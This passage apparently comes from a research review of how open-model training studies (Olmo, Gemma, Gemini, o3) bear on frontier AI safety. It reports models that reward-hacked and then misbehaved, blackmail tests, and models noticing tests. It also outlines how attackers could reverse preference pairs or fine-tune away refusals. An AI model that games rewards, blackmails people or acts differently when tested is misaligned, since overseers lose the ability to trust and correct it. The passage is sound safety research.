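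How researchers build such a test model can affect the result. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that researchers have given a known behaviour to test whether interpretability methods can find it. The researchers could build the behaviour into the original post-training of OLMo 2 1B, but for Google's Gemma they had to add another round of DPO after the developer had finished. The training method affected how easily the interpretability methods found the behaviour, and regenerating the training data by another process made it consistently harder to find. A test model built with Olmo's full recipe is probably more realistic than one made by adding a behaviour to finished weights.

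*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 7B Olmo model that learned to exploit flaws in its rewards and then misbehaved in other tests. The researchers also used synthetic documents in that run, so it does not show what Ai2's ordinary training would do. But it suggests that different reinforcement learning tasks could have produced a different answer about reward-seeking.

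Other researchers can pursue these questions because vigji published the code, the documents, the trained adapters and all the test outputs. Apollo has also released its documents, according to the discussion under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*. Researchers outside OpenAI still depend on the company for the o3 checkpoints.

### Whether these findings apply to frontier models

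The Olmo models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and a much larger model may learn different things from the same data. Within the range that outsiders have tested, the problems do not seem to disappear as models get larger. DPO weakened refusals in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and formatting instructions had a stronger effect in OLMo 2 32B than in the 7B version. But all of these models were trained on Ai2's data, so the results are weak evidence about other developers' recipes.

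Google DeepMind's experiments are a better test because they involve a commercial model, Gemini, with its own training recipe. They support the finding that deleting suspect examples often fails. Google's team saw this with different traits and full access to the model, so it is unlikely to be only a quirk of Olmo or of cheap training runs.

Olmo's SFT model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it also almost never noticed that it had the opportunity. An outsider who tested only Olmo might have concluded that its SFT data prevents blackmail, when the model was probably not capable enough. After training on the same Olmo data, Olmo's base model also expressed much less negative emotion than Gemini's, so pretraining affects the outcome too.

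The role of each training stage may not carry over to other models either. In Olmo 3, DPO weakened refusals and RLVR made the model mention tests more often. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, with little contribution from reinforcement learning. The team warns against applying this finding to other model families or even to future versions of Gemini. The o3 results support that warning, because reinforcement learning had a large effect there.

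Findings about a particular stage or dataset are therefore weak evidence about a frontier model, though the methods used to obtain them transfer better. Google DeepMind used Olmo's prompts and answers as a comparison for Gemini. The comparison worked because the two recipes differ. An outside group could have designed that experiment, but only Google could run it because Gemini's base model is not public.

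Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because it takes so many resources. He thinks more funding and commitment could solve this problem. He describes modern post-training as many rounds in which the model writes new answers and a reward model or judge scores them. Most of the Olmo studies examine a single pass through SFT, DPO and RLVR, so a behaviour that builds up over many rounds might not appear in them.

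### Whether published safety data helps attackers

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals could also use published safety data. Xiao and Aranguri made OLMo 2 safer by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in preference pairs that rewarded harmful compliance. An attacker could make the same swap in pairs that reward refusal, to train the model to comply with harmful requests.

For a model whose weights are already public, this adds little to what attackers can do. EleutherAI's post *Deep Ignorance* argues that refusal training has a plausible chance of working only while people use the model through an interface the developer monitors. The 2025 paper behind the post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, cites Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. A little further training can bring the hidden abilities back. An attacker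 can write the necessary examples or find them elsewhere, and the Goodfire results show that even well-meant preference data can accidentally weaken refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* proposes filtering pretraining data, a stronger defence that Casper and colleagues reviewed. A developer using this approach can publish the text that remains and the refusal examples, but should withhold the material it removed.

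The worry is more serious if a developer uses the same safety data for a closed model. Attackers cannot retrain that model, but they could search the published prompts for kinds of requests that its training did not cover. As with a reward model, the developer could let vetted outside researchers examine the data first and publish it only after retiring the model. Those researchers could still find pairs that teach harmful compliance, as Goodfire did in Dolci, but the public would learn of them later.
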